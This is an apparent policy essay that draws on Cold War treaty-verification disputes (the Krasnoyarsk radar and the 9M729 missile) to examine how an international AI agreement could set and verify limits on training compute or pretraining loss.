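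The United States insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar without conditions. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), it refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. It also threatened to declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough to legally justify a response. Some American officials looked for ways to spare Moscow embarrassment. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* favoured letting the Soviet Union salvage part of its investment for other uses, together with a joint statement on the treaty.

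The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar unconditionally in September 1989. A month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had been "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort it out, though Katayev's note had answered the legal question nearly three years earlier.

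The radar was probably never much of a threat. Bunn reports that it was designed for a frequency less than a tenth of that of modern missile-defence radars, which would have made its tracking less accurate. A US congressional team that visited in 1987 found fragile windows and a reliance on outside power, which would be unlikely features in a building meant to manage a nuclear battle. Bunn thinks the Soviet Union put an early-warning radar in an illegal place to save money, because the legal alternative was one or two radars in remote north-eastern Siberia.

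The Krasnoyarsk radar was therefore a breach that posed little danger, but the United States was still right to insist on its removal. If the accuser had to show that each misplaced radar was dangerous, the parties would be arguing about purpose again, and the location rule would be useless. An AI agreement would face the same choice over data centres, whose use is also hard to judge from outside. A limit on where the largest clusters of chips may be located, or on how their owners connect them, would be easier to enforce than a limit on what the owners intend to do with them, but it would also catch some harmless facilities.

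Even the location rule was open to dispute. It covered radars deployed "in the future", but the treaty had no test for when an upgraded radar became a new one. The United States described its new equipment at Thule and Fylingdales as a modernisation of old radars.

### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The negotiators were less careful about the danger that one side would quietly upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down nuclear warheads. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing such equipment "in an ABM mode" but did not define the phrase.

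In April 1972, seven weeks before the signing, the American delegation gave its own definition. A radar would qualify if, for example, it took measurements while an ABM interceptor was being tested at the same test range, unless it was there for safety or to record the test. The Soviet Union never accepted this definition as binding.

The gap soon mattered. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet Union operated an anti-aircraft radar during missile-defence tests at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The United States complained, and the activity stopped shortly afterwards. The two sides then spent years working out what the phrase meant:

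- In 1978 they agreed on a definition, which remained secret. Under the part that the US government described, a radar had to do something like guide an interceptor, or track a strategic missile while an ABM radar was guiding an interceptor. The American commissioner, Buchheim (1978), in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, added that a missile merely passing through a radar's field of view did not count.
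- In 1985 they agreed not to launch interceptors at a test range, or strategic missiles towards it, while anti-aircraft equipment was operating there. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985) makes an exception for the sudden appearance of a hostile or unidentified aircraft, which the country must report within 30 days.

The 1985 rule is much easier to check than the original. An observer needs to establish only that two activities took place at the same range at the same time, without working out what the radar was doing. The parties took 13 years to agree on this rule. Even then, the US government reported in 1990 that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the ban. The US based this finding on its own 1972 definition, and acknowledged that it knew of no violations of the definition both sides had accepted.

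### How the INF Treaty measured range

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional, but left missiles launched from ships and aircraft legal. The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 of the banned missiles.

The treaty text, as FAS reproduces it, defines range differently for new ballistic and cruise missiles. For a ballistic missile, which coasts for most of its flight, range is the greatest distance it has flown in a test. For a cruise missile, which flies like an aircraft, range is the distance the standard design could cover before running out of fuel.

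A rival watching a test flight cannot see how much fuel the missile holds. Suppose a cruise missile burns 0.2 kg of fuel per kilometre. With 95 kg of usable fuel, it could fly 475 km and would be legal. With another 10 kg, or about 12 litres, it could fly 525 km and would be banned. A government could also limit its tests of a long-range missile to short distances, so a record of short flights would not prove that the missile was legal.

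The INF Treaty made an exception for testing, because engineers often test a ship's missile on land first. A cruise missile could fly any distance from a fixed launcher at a test site if the launcher was used only for tests and looked different from launchers for banned missiles. The exception applied only to a missile "which is not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode". Each side could check the launcher by satellite, but this last condition depended on what the owner planned to do with the missile.

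### The 9M729 dispute

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* says that Russia exploited this exception to develop the 9M729 cruise missile. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, as if it were meant for ships or aircraft, then flew it less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each flight looked legal by itself. To prove a violation, the United States had to show that the missile was the same in both sets of tests.

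Coats explained this in November 2018, more than four years after the first public accusation. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* and CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* show how slowly the details came out.

| Date | What the United States made public |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. The report gave no name, details or evidence. |
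| 2017 | The kinds of information American officials had given Russia privately |
| November 2017 | The missile's Russian name, 9M729 |
| November 2018 | How Russia had combined the two sets of tests |

The United States had reason to withhold details. Coats complained that Russia kept asking for more information to work out how the Americans had detected the violation. Tracking data precise enough to convince a sceptic might also have shown Russia how to hide its next test. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests another reason, that the case was less straightforward than many people had assumed and so harder to present as a "smoking gun".

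Secrecy also helped Russia. Russia did not acknowledge the missile until the United States published its name. It then insisted the range was only 480 km, a figure its artillery chief repeated in TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty*. Allied governments might see some of the intelligence, but the public had to choose between the American and Russian statements.

In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile and show that it could not fly a prohibited distance. In return, it wanted the United States to show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missiles and their launchers.

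On 23 January, Russia showed foreign military attachés a launcher and the canister that holds the 9M729 missile. According to TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729*, the missile was 53 cm longer than the 9M728, an earlier, permitted missile, and had a more powerful warhead and a new guidance system. No Americans attended. US officials correctly objected that displaying a canister on the ground could not show how far the missile could fly.

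Podvig (2019), in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, nevertheless thought the United States owed a more specific reply. The Russian artillery chief had said that every surface-to-surface missile test at the site from 2008 to 2014, except those of intercontinental missiles, stayed below the treaty limit. Podvig wanted American officials to say plainly whether that was false. The request was reasonable because Coats had already disclosed the long flights, and the United States could have denied the Russian claim without revealing how it knew.

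The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later. Stronger public evidence appeared only after Russia began using the missile in Ukraine. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had launched it 23 times since August and that one had flown 1,200 km, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Reuters also reviewed images of debris marked "9M729", which outside analysts called consistent with the missile but not definitive (Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Says Russia Fired Treaty-Breaking Missile 23 Times*). A flight of 1,200 km fits the American account much better than the Russian one, although Ukraine is not a neutral source and Russia could have extended the missile's range after 2019.

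Inspections might have produced evidence that both sides could discuss openly, but the INF Treaty's inspection rights lasted only 13 years and expired in 2001. By the time the dispute began, neither government could demand to measure a missile's fuel tank. An AI agreement that let its inspection rights lapse would leave governments relying on intelligence they could not publish.

### Commissions that needed both sides to agree

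Each treaty created a joint commission to discuss compliance questions. The ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission met in private at least twice a year, and the two governments supplied information "on a voluntary basis". Either side could call a meeting of the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission. Neither commission had a neutral member or the power to rule against a party, so the accused government had to consent to any conclusion.

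The earlier commission still had some success. When the United States suspected the Soviet Union of building new missile silos in breach of a related agreement, Soviet officials explained that the structures were command centres, and eventually laid out pieces of them where American satellites could see. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, nonetheless called the commission an "Orwellian memory-hole" in 1985. Bunn, who quotes him, thinks he was wrong.

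Both men were partly right. The commission worked well when the accused country could explain what it was doing, or stop, without losing much. The Krasnoyarsk radar was expensive and embarrassing to admit to, and five years of complaints in the commission and through other diplomatic channels achieved little. The INF commission met about the 9M729 missile in November 2016 and December 2017 but did not resolve the dispute.

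A dissatisfied party could still act alone by withdrawing, which both treaties allowed on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". Bunn argues that leaving the ABM Treaty over Krasnoyarsk would have removed the Soviet Union's incentive to dismantle the radar. The outcome supports him, but in 1989 the Soviet Union wanted better relations and a new arms treaty. Russia was under much less pressure to concede in 2019, so more patience might not have saved the INF Treaty. An AI agreement should offer an option between endless discussion and withdrawal, such as a panel that can make a finding without the accused party's consent.

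### When vague wording helps

Diplomats often defend deliberate vagueness in a treaty as "constructive ambiguity". Rivals who cannot agree on one definition may agree on everything else, and insisting on the definition could prevent them from reaching any treaty. The disputed case may never arise, and if it does, they can discuss it with the treaty already in force and some experience of working together.

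The history of the phrase "tested in an ABM mode" is good evidence for this view. Both sides signed the treaty knowing they had not agreed on what the phrase meant, and they settled most of the problem later. But they could do this because the Soviet Union was willing to stop the tests that had caused the complaint.

The ABM Treaty also left the word "deployment" undefined. In 1987 parts of two dismantled radars turned up near an electronics plant in Gomel, in what is now Belarus. The Reagan administration called this illegal deployment before its inspectors had seen the parts. The inspectors reportedly found the radars in pieces, as the Soviet Union had said, but the administration did not drop the charge. Vague wording can therefore support a false alarm, just as the loosely worded exemption for space-tracking radars gave the Soviet Union an excuse for a real violation.

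Vague wording explains much less of the INF dispute than of the ABM dispute. The 500 km limit was very clear, and the United States said the 9M729 missile violated it. The parties lacked evidence they could examine together, and a better definition would not have provided it.

Technology can also make a treaty's wording vague after the parties have signed it. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against "strategic" ballistic missiles, but as defences against shorter-range missiles improved, it became unclear which of those defences the treaty covered. The parties signed agreed statements on the boundary in 1997, 25 years after the treaty, according to the Acronym Institute. Regular reviews that can change definitions, as under the Montreal Protocol, address this problem better than harder bargaining at the start.

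The negotiators had foreseen one such change and agreed in 1972 that the two sides would discuss specific limits on any future missile defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. They did not make clear enough what either side could do in the meantime. When President Reagan began a large research programme on space-based defences in the 1980s, his administration claimed that the treaty allowed it to test the new technologies in space. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* defended that reading, arguing that the text was "at best ambiguous". Bunn replies that the treaty banned such tests and that the Soviet Union had repeatedly accepted the ban, so American negotiators could have turned it into an explicit joint statement at any time. He thinks the administration did not want to be bound by one.

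The treaty would have left much less room for this argument if it had explicitly banned tests of any new kind of space-based defence until the two sides agreed on limits. An AI agreement needs a similar default for training methods that nobody has invented yet.

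## Limits on training compute

A limit on training compute caps the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model, whatever the model is for. This avoids questions about purpose, which helped prolong the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar because the ABM Treaty exempted radars with a particular purpose. Like the Montreal Protocol's limits on tonnes of CFCs, a compute limit restricts an input that governments can measure rather than a harm they can't measure.

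### Counting the operations

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. For most language models, the standard estimate for pretraining is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model learns to predict. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

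A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Ten thousand H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick, would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) in three weeks if each managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. That is above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act assigns a general-purpose model "systemic risk", but below the 10²⁶ at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report their training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, lists both thresholds. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

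A treaty would have to define the terms in this formula carefully. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Counting only the parameters in use gives roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure that Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite, while counting all of them gives about 6 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold. Chips also work faster with less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that a company could not reduce its total by switching formats.

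### What the count leaves out

The formula covers pretraining only, and companies have several other ways to make a model more capable.

- **Post-training** can add important abilities for much less compute. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include it.
- **Synthetic data** is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 200-billion-parameter model that writes 10 trillion tokens uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. None of this appears in the new model's total.
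- **Distillation** trains a model to imitate a stronger one's answers. The new model gains abilities that cost the stronger model's developer far more compute to create.
- **Computation at the time of use** lets a finished model work longer on a problem and often solve harder ones. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends.

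A broader definition would catch more of this activity but would be harder to check. An inspector might have to find out, for example, which model wrote a company's training data and how much compute that took.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 does not wait for a trigger, but it is useful for designing one, because it spells out most of what a compute rule has to settle. Training falls into three bands:

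- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data in advance. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.

Post-training has a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so people could keep using old models but not improve them much. This version requires written approval, whereas MIRI's other version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, treats silence as consent.

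The 10²⁴ ceiling is about one-eighteenth of the compute in the worked example above, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose this ceiling to leave a margin for better training methods. They acknowledge that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and call their numbers guesses.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner of unregistered chips could reach the supervised range of training compute, but reaching the illegal range would be impractical. Inspectors would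 also track new chips from the factory to their destination.

A ceiling on compute does little if new methods let developers train equally capable models with less. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, allow it outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this plausible. But they concede that a small team exploring a different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers. The draft also bans work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, a phrase open to the same disputes as "tested in an ABM mode" in the ABM Treaty.

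**Verification.** If the agreement's technical body cannot verify well enough what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. This is stronger than the IAEA's rule, which lets the Board choose whether to act. But the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could block an order to switch off its own chips.

Under one version of the draft, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't resolve the complaint, it goes to an Executive Council, which can order an inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's ruling. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can order an inspection only if both agree, so the accused country can block it. In the other version, a 15-member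 council approves inspections by majority vote.

A government with credible evidence of a violation could still act alone. The draft lists sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence, and think an explicit threat of force would deter cheating. But a dispute over one blocked inspection could escalate quickly. Majority voting would reduce that risk, but the two powers might not join an agreement that let other countries outvote them.

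### A treaty in which compute leads to an audit

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block any training run above a critical threshold. Under the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, crossing a compute threshold would instead oblige a developer to accept audits of its models, security and management. Government AI safety institutes would test the model periodically during development, with access to its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the governments in the treaty would have to ensure that development paused.

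A false alarm at the compute stage leads to an audit of the company rather than a halt, so governments can accept a lower threshold. Scholefield and colleagues leave the number to the safety institutes. The other proposals they review set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

The pause depends on a judgement that the proposed treaty does not define. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the treaty requires a pause only if they determine that it does. It does not specify what happens if an institute has too little evidence to conclude either. Institutes may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so the United States would have to trust a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model, and vice versa.

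### What a rival could see

A government can check some parts of a compute limit with methods it already has, but checking others depends on its rival's consent or on unfinished technology.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | How many chips each buyer received | Smuggled and resold chips | Sellers have records, but sharing them with a rival is a proposal |
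| Satellite images | Large buildings, power lines and waste heat | Smaller sites, and what the chips are doing | In use today |
| Electricity use | Sites with unusually high demand | Chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power | Utilities have the data, but foreign access is a proposal |
| Inspected clusters | How many chips are present and whether any leave | Sites nobody declared | Possible at once if governments agree |
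| Checks on workloads | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Faked or disguised work | Rough methods exist, but tamper-proof ones are a proposal |

Sales records are a good starting point because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. AI Frontiers suggests comparing manufacturers' records with the computing power that each country declares. Like the IAEA's material balance, this comparison would leave an unexplained difference. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. With that much uncertainty, the comparison could miss enough chips for a major training run.

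How easily a rival could find a hidden cluster depends on the cluster's size. The table combines Scher and colleagues' assessment of this with the time each cluster would take to reach two possible ceilings on training compute. The power figures assume 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling.

| Number of H100s | Power for the chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Could a rival find it? |
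|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | 1 day | Yes, it is hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 1 day | 12 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 12 days | 4 months | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.07 MW | 4 months | 3 years | It may be quite difficult |

A lower limit leaves a larger safety margin but is harder to enforce. A government that hid 1,000 chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and its rival might not notice. *Is a pause enforceable?* raises the possibility that every such policy has a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police.

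Inspectors would see much more from inside a data centre. They could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which also rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves as highly feasible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes another IAEA practice, comparing buildings with their design plans to check for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

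Establishing what the chips are doing is harder. Power draw may distinguish training from ordinary use, but this is more difficult at a site that mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the work a company has declared and compare the results. Scher and colleagues suggest slowing the connections between chips, since training has usually needed much faster connections than running a finished model does, but *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that this might do little to slow reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

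Engineers may eventually build chips that securely report their own location and activity. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips secure against a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Sceptics quoted by AI Frontiers point out that a state could fake readings from today's monitoring tools. AI Frontiers argues that on-site inspectors could manage without better tools if they could also read a company's internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. This is convincing for declared companies, but such inspections would not find a secret one.

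Developers may also learn to train large models on scattered hardware. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) warns that they could arrange their chips to escape registration, and concludes that regulations must be designed to catch this. The draft by Scher and colleagues would limit the memory of unregistered clusters, as well as their speed, to discourage the practice. If training ever worked well across thousands of consumer devices, methods that rely on finding AI chips would stop working.

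### How a fixed ceiling ages

Better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of 3× a year, within the 2–6× range given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, after two years 10²⁵ FLOP would buy what takes

10²⁵ × 3 × 3 = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

today. To hold capability steady, governments would have to cut the ceiling to a ninth of its original value, about 1.1 × 10²⁴.

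The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets a median of about 10× from direct comparisons of models, but individual results run from 2× to 400×, and the paper calls the method unreliable. The highest of the three overall estimates is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which compares the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of ability.

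| Yearly gain | Estimate from | What 10²⁵ FLOP buys after two years, in today's FLOP | Ceiling that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 10× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10²⁷ | 10²³ |
| 60× | MIRI | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach isolates improvements in the training method. The higher figures also include better data and distillation, which help a developer reach a level that another developer has already reached. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better data. The speed of catching up matters more for a treaty, because a government wants to know how soon a rival could reach a known dangerous capability without exceeding the compute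 limit. The 60× figure depends on subjective weights, and a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought that 60× was too high and 3× was too low.

Algorithmic progress may be slower under a compute ceiling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The benefit of the switch grew with the size of the training run, from about 6× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 28× at 10¹⁷ and 352× at the scale of 2023. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that measured progress would have been much smaller if compute had not been growing. A fixed ceiling would remove that growth. But the same history shows that one invention can make a ceiling obsolete with little warning.

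Governments would therefore need to revise the ceiling often. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggest doing so every couple of months. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could lower the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If they disagreed, the old ceiling would stay and become more permissive every month. It would be safer to schedule regular reductions that take effect unless both governments vote to stop them. The Montreal Protocol used this kind of default for its 50% cut in CFCs.

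As ceilings are lowered, violations would eventually become hard to detect. Today a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10,000 H100s about 12 days. If training efficiency improved 3× a year, about 100 H100s could achieve the same result in the same time after roughly four years. If it improved 10× a year, they could do so after two. This is the best argument for restricting research as well as compute, even though restrictions on research are hard to verify.

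### Breakout time for AI

A proposal published in September 2026 would set the limits by working backwards from a breakout time, as the Iran deal did. Governments would choose the most capable models and the largest stocks of chips they could permit while keeping a skilled, well-funded team at least two to three years from dangerous AI. The proposal defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. Because the estimate could be badly wrong, the target is long enough to give confidence that there would be at least one year to detect a violation and respond.

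As in the Iran deal, the two limits can offset each other, so a treaty could permit a stronger model if it allowed fewer chips. If somebody released a powerful model that anyone could download, the treaty would permit fewer chips.

The target is demanding. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train and that the methods for training it already exist. A country with 100,000 H100s could train it in about four months. For training to take at least two years, the country could have no more than about 16,000 H100s, or about 1,600 if the model needed only 10²⁶ FLOP. The lowest estimate of the number of H100s smuggled into China is far above both limits.

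Under the proposal, governments might have to undo some existing AI progress. Its author expects that, at the current pace, AI will be able to improve itself without human help within one or two years. Because this is shorter than the target, he or she favours destroying the files of some of the strongest existing models. Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips instead, which they think might extend the breakout time to a decade or more. They decided that monitoring was enough and that the extra time was not clearly worth losing useful AI services.

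Breakout time is harder to calculate for AI than for uranium. The Iran negotiators knew roughly how much uranium a bomb requires and how fast a centrifuge works. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and developers use existing models to help build new ones, so progress could speed up as a country got closer to building one. Two governments could agree on a breakout time of two years and still calculate very different compute limits from it.

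### A poor measure of danger that rivals can check

Critics of compute thresholds object that compute is a poor measure of danger. The link between compute and capability is a pattern observed in past models, and the link between capability and harm is even weaker. A large model for medical research could exceed the ceiling and be harmless, while a small model distilled from a dangerous one could stay well below it.

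Supporters of compute limits largely accept that compute is only an indirect measure of a model's abilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Among the alternatives that Scholefield and colleagues review, the quality of training data has no standard measure that governments can use, and the number of parameters is harder to monitor than compute. Compute requires physical chips from a small number of suppliers, so a rival can estimate it without relying on the developer's word.

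This reply works best for large pretraining runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is much weaker for post-training, which can take far less compute, and for running a finished model, which can look like ordinary service to customers. Compute is therefore a good basis for deciding which developers must admit inspectors, but a low total should not exempt a model from a pause if there is other evidence that it is dangerous.

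## OpenAI's proposal to limit AI by prediction error

A compute ceiling gets looser every year because developers learn to train better models with the same number of operations. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested instead limiting how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which is closer to the result of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, pretraining.

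Developers would agree on "common limits" based on prediction error and other measures. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One proposed milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the key passage and notes that several OpenAI employees quickly told critics it was not a specific proposal.

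Pachocki names an indicator but no threshold, test procedure or judge. His default outcome is sensible because the limit would hold until developers reached the milestone, and a company could not escape the limit by prolonging the argument.

### How the measure works

A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score it, the tester looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, takes the natural logarithm, reverses the sign, and averages the results over the whole text, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*:

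loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token. Researchers call the result cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three correct tokens, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3 = 0.77. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

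The test runs the base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, on "held-out" text that the developer kept out of the training data.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki released the figures for 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards, all tested on the company's unpublished code. The middle column below converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

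| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model or capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Models begin to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50% | Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" |

Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss came suddenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one.

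The last row of the table is an extrapolation, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This makes it hard to choose a threshold. The series shows when earlier abilities arrived, but not whether 0.70 is more dangerous than 0.72.

Pachocki also concedes that the lowest possible loss is unknown. It is above zero because some text is unpredictable. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.60, but only 17% if it were 0.40.

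### Why it might work better than compute

If a company finds a way to train the same model with a third of the compute, it can train a stronger model without exceeding a limit on FLOP. A limit on loss would prevent this, because the better method would only let the company reach the limit sooner. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought the measure "much better than just compute" for this reason, since much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency. Governments would not have to keep lowering a loss limit to offset better pretraining.

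A limit on loss also gives early warning. Loss falls gradually during pretraining, so a developer can measure it along the way and stop before reaching the limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

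### Two companies, two kinds of token

The formula averages over tokens, and companies divide text into tokens differently. A model with shorter tokens has less text to predict at each step, so its loss per token is lower even if it predicts the text no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. A limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than they are.

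The remedy is to measure against the text instead of the tokens. Loss is in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, and dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts it to bits. Dividing again by the average length of a token gives the number of bits needed per byte of text, where a byte is roughly one English letter:

bits per byte = loss ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token)

Suppose two models both report a loss of 2.0 nats per token. If the first model's tokens average 4.5 bytes, its loss is 2.0 ÷ (0.693 × 4.5) = 0.64 bits per byte. If the second model's tokens average 3.5 bytes, its loss is 0.82 bits per byte, so the first model is considerably better. Two equally good models with these token lengths, each with a loss of 0.70 bits per byte, would report losses of 2.18 and 1.70 nats per token.

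OpenAI's employees replied, correctly, that this adjustment is not hard to make, but a treaty would have to require it. OpenAI's own published figures may also need it, because the company changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his blog a concern that the figures do not correct for this change.

### Which text, and who holds it

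Even when scores use the same units, each score applies only to the text used in its test. Each company now measures loss on its own code, so the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Held-out text is always a mixture. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, built a test that measures how well a model fits 546 separate domains of English text and code, because a single average hides the differences among them. The mixture can even decide which model comes out ahead. In this invented example, lower is better:

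| | Code | Prose | Half code, half prose | 80% code, 20% prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, bits per byte | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Model B, bits per byte | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.71 |

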